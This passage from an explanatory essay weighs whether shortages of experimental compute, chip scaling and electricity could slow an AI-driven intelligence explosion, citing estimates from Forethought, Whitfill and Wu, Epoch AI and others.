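We can only guess how much of Forethought's effective compute would go into intelligence. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The gap between each of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one. On this estimate, 3.6 of the six orders of magnitude go into numbers and speed. A laboratory with 30 million such researchers would be extraordinary, but much of the change would be a speed explosion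 in Hutter's sense.

Hutter himself thought an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware was implausible, even with better algorithms. He gave little argument for this, and algorithms have since improved a great deal. A study Tadepalli uses found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But human researchers made those gains while their budgets for experiments were growing, so the gains don't show what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

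### Experiments, chips and power stations

Practical limits may slow AI progress long before it reaches physical limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible shortages: human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, and computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. The main concern for a software explosion is a shortage of computing power for experiments, because an idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone has tested it.

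Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the problem through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Suppose researchers and computing power matter equally at the start, and a laboratory gets a million times more researchers but no more computers for experiments. With an elasticity of 2, its effective research effort rises about 250,000-fold. With an elasticity of 1 it rises 1,000-fold, with 0.5 it roughly doubles, and with 0 it does not rise at all. Tadepalli says the available estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, so they are compatible with anything from a huge explosion to none. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the bottlenecks do not clearly look strong enough to stop AI from improving very quickly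 once it has automated AI research.

The case for a slowdown is stronger for hardware. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems might grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 if companies build systems costing $140 billion. The post projects that growth would slow to 1.4-fold a year once companies can't increase their spending further, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050. The slowdown would leave less computing power for experiments just when AI researchers could make the most use of it.

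Electricity is another constraint. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that energy savings will offset less of the growth in demand than they used to. The largest operators' data centres already use only about 1.1 times as much power as the computers inside them, so better cooling and power supply can save less than a tenth of their power. Chips are also becoming harder to improve, while AI systems that reason at length can use almost any amount of computing power. Forethought's hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity is fewer than seven doublings, after which more chips require more power stations.

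If the energy supply grew by 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy grew in the 2010s, it would take about 270 years to multiply by 3,000. But Epoch AI describes a minimal solar power system, designed by Damon Binder for an economy with abundant robot labour, that he found could double within weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, the same increase would take less than a year. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that robots can build solar panels and more robots without waiting for people.

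*The industrial explosion* expects AI to begin by directing human manual workers, making ordinary workers about as productive as the best ones are today. This could happen fairly quickly because it needs no new machines. But it would enlarge the physical economy only by a moderate factor before reaching the limits of what people can do, so growth on Binder's timescale would have to come later, from robots.
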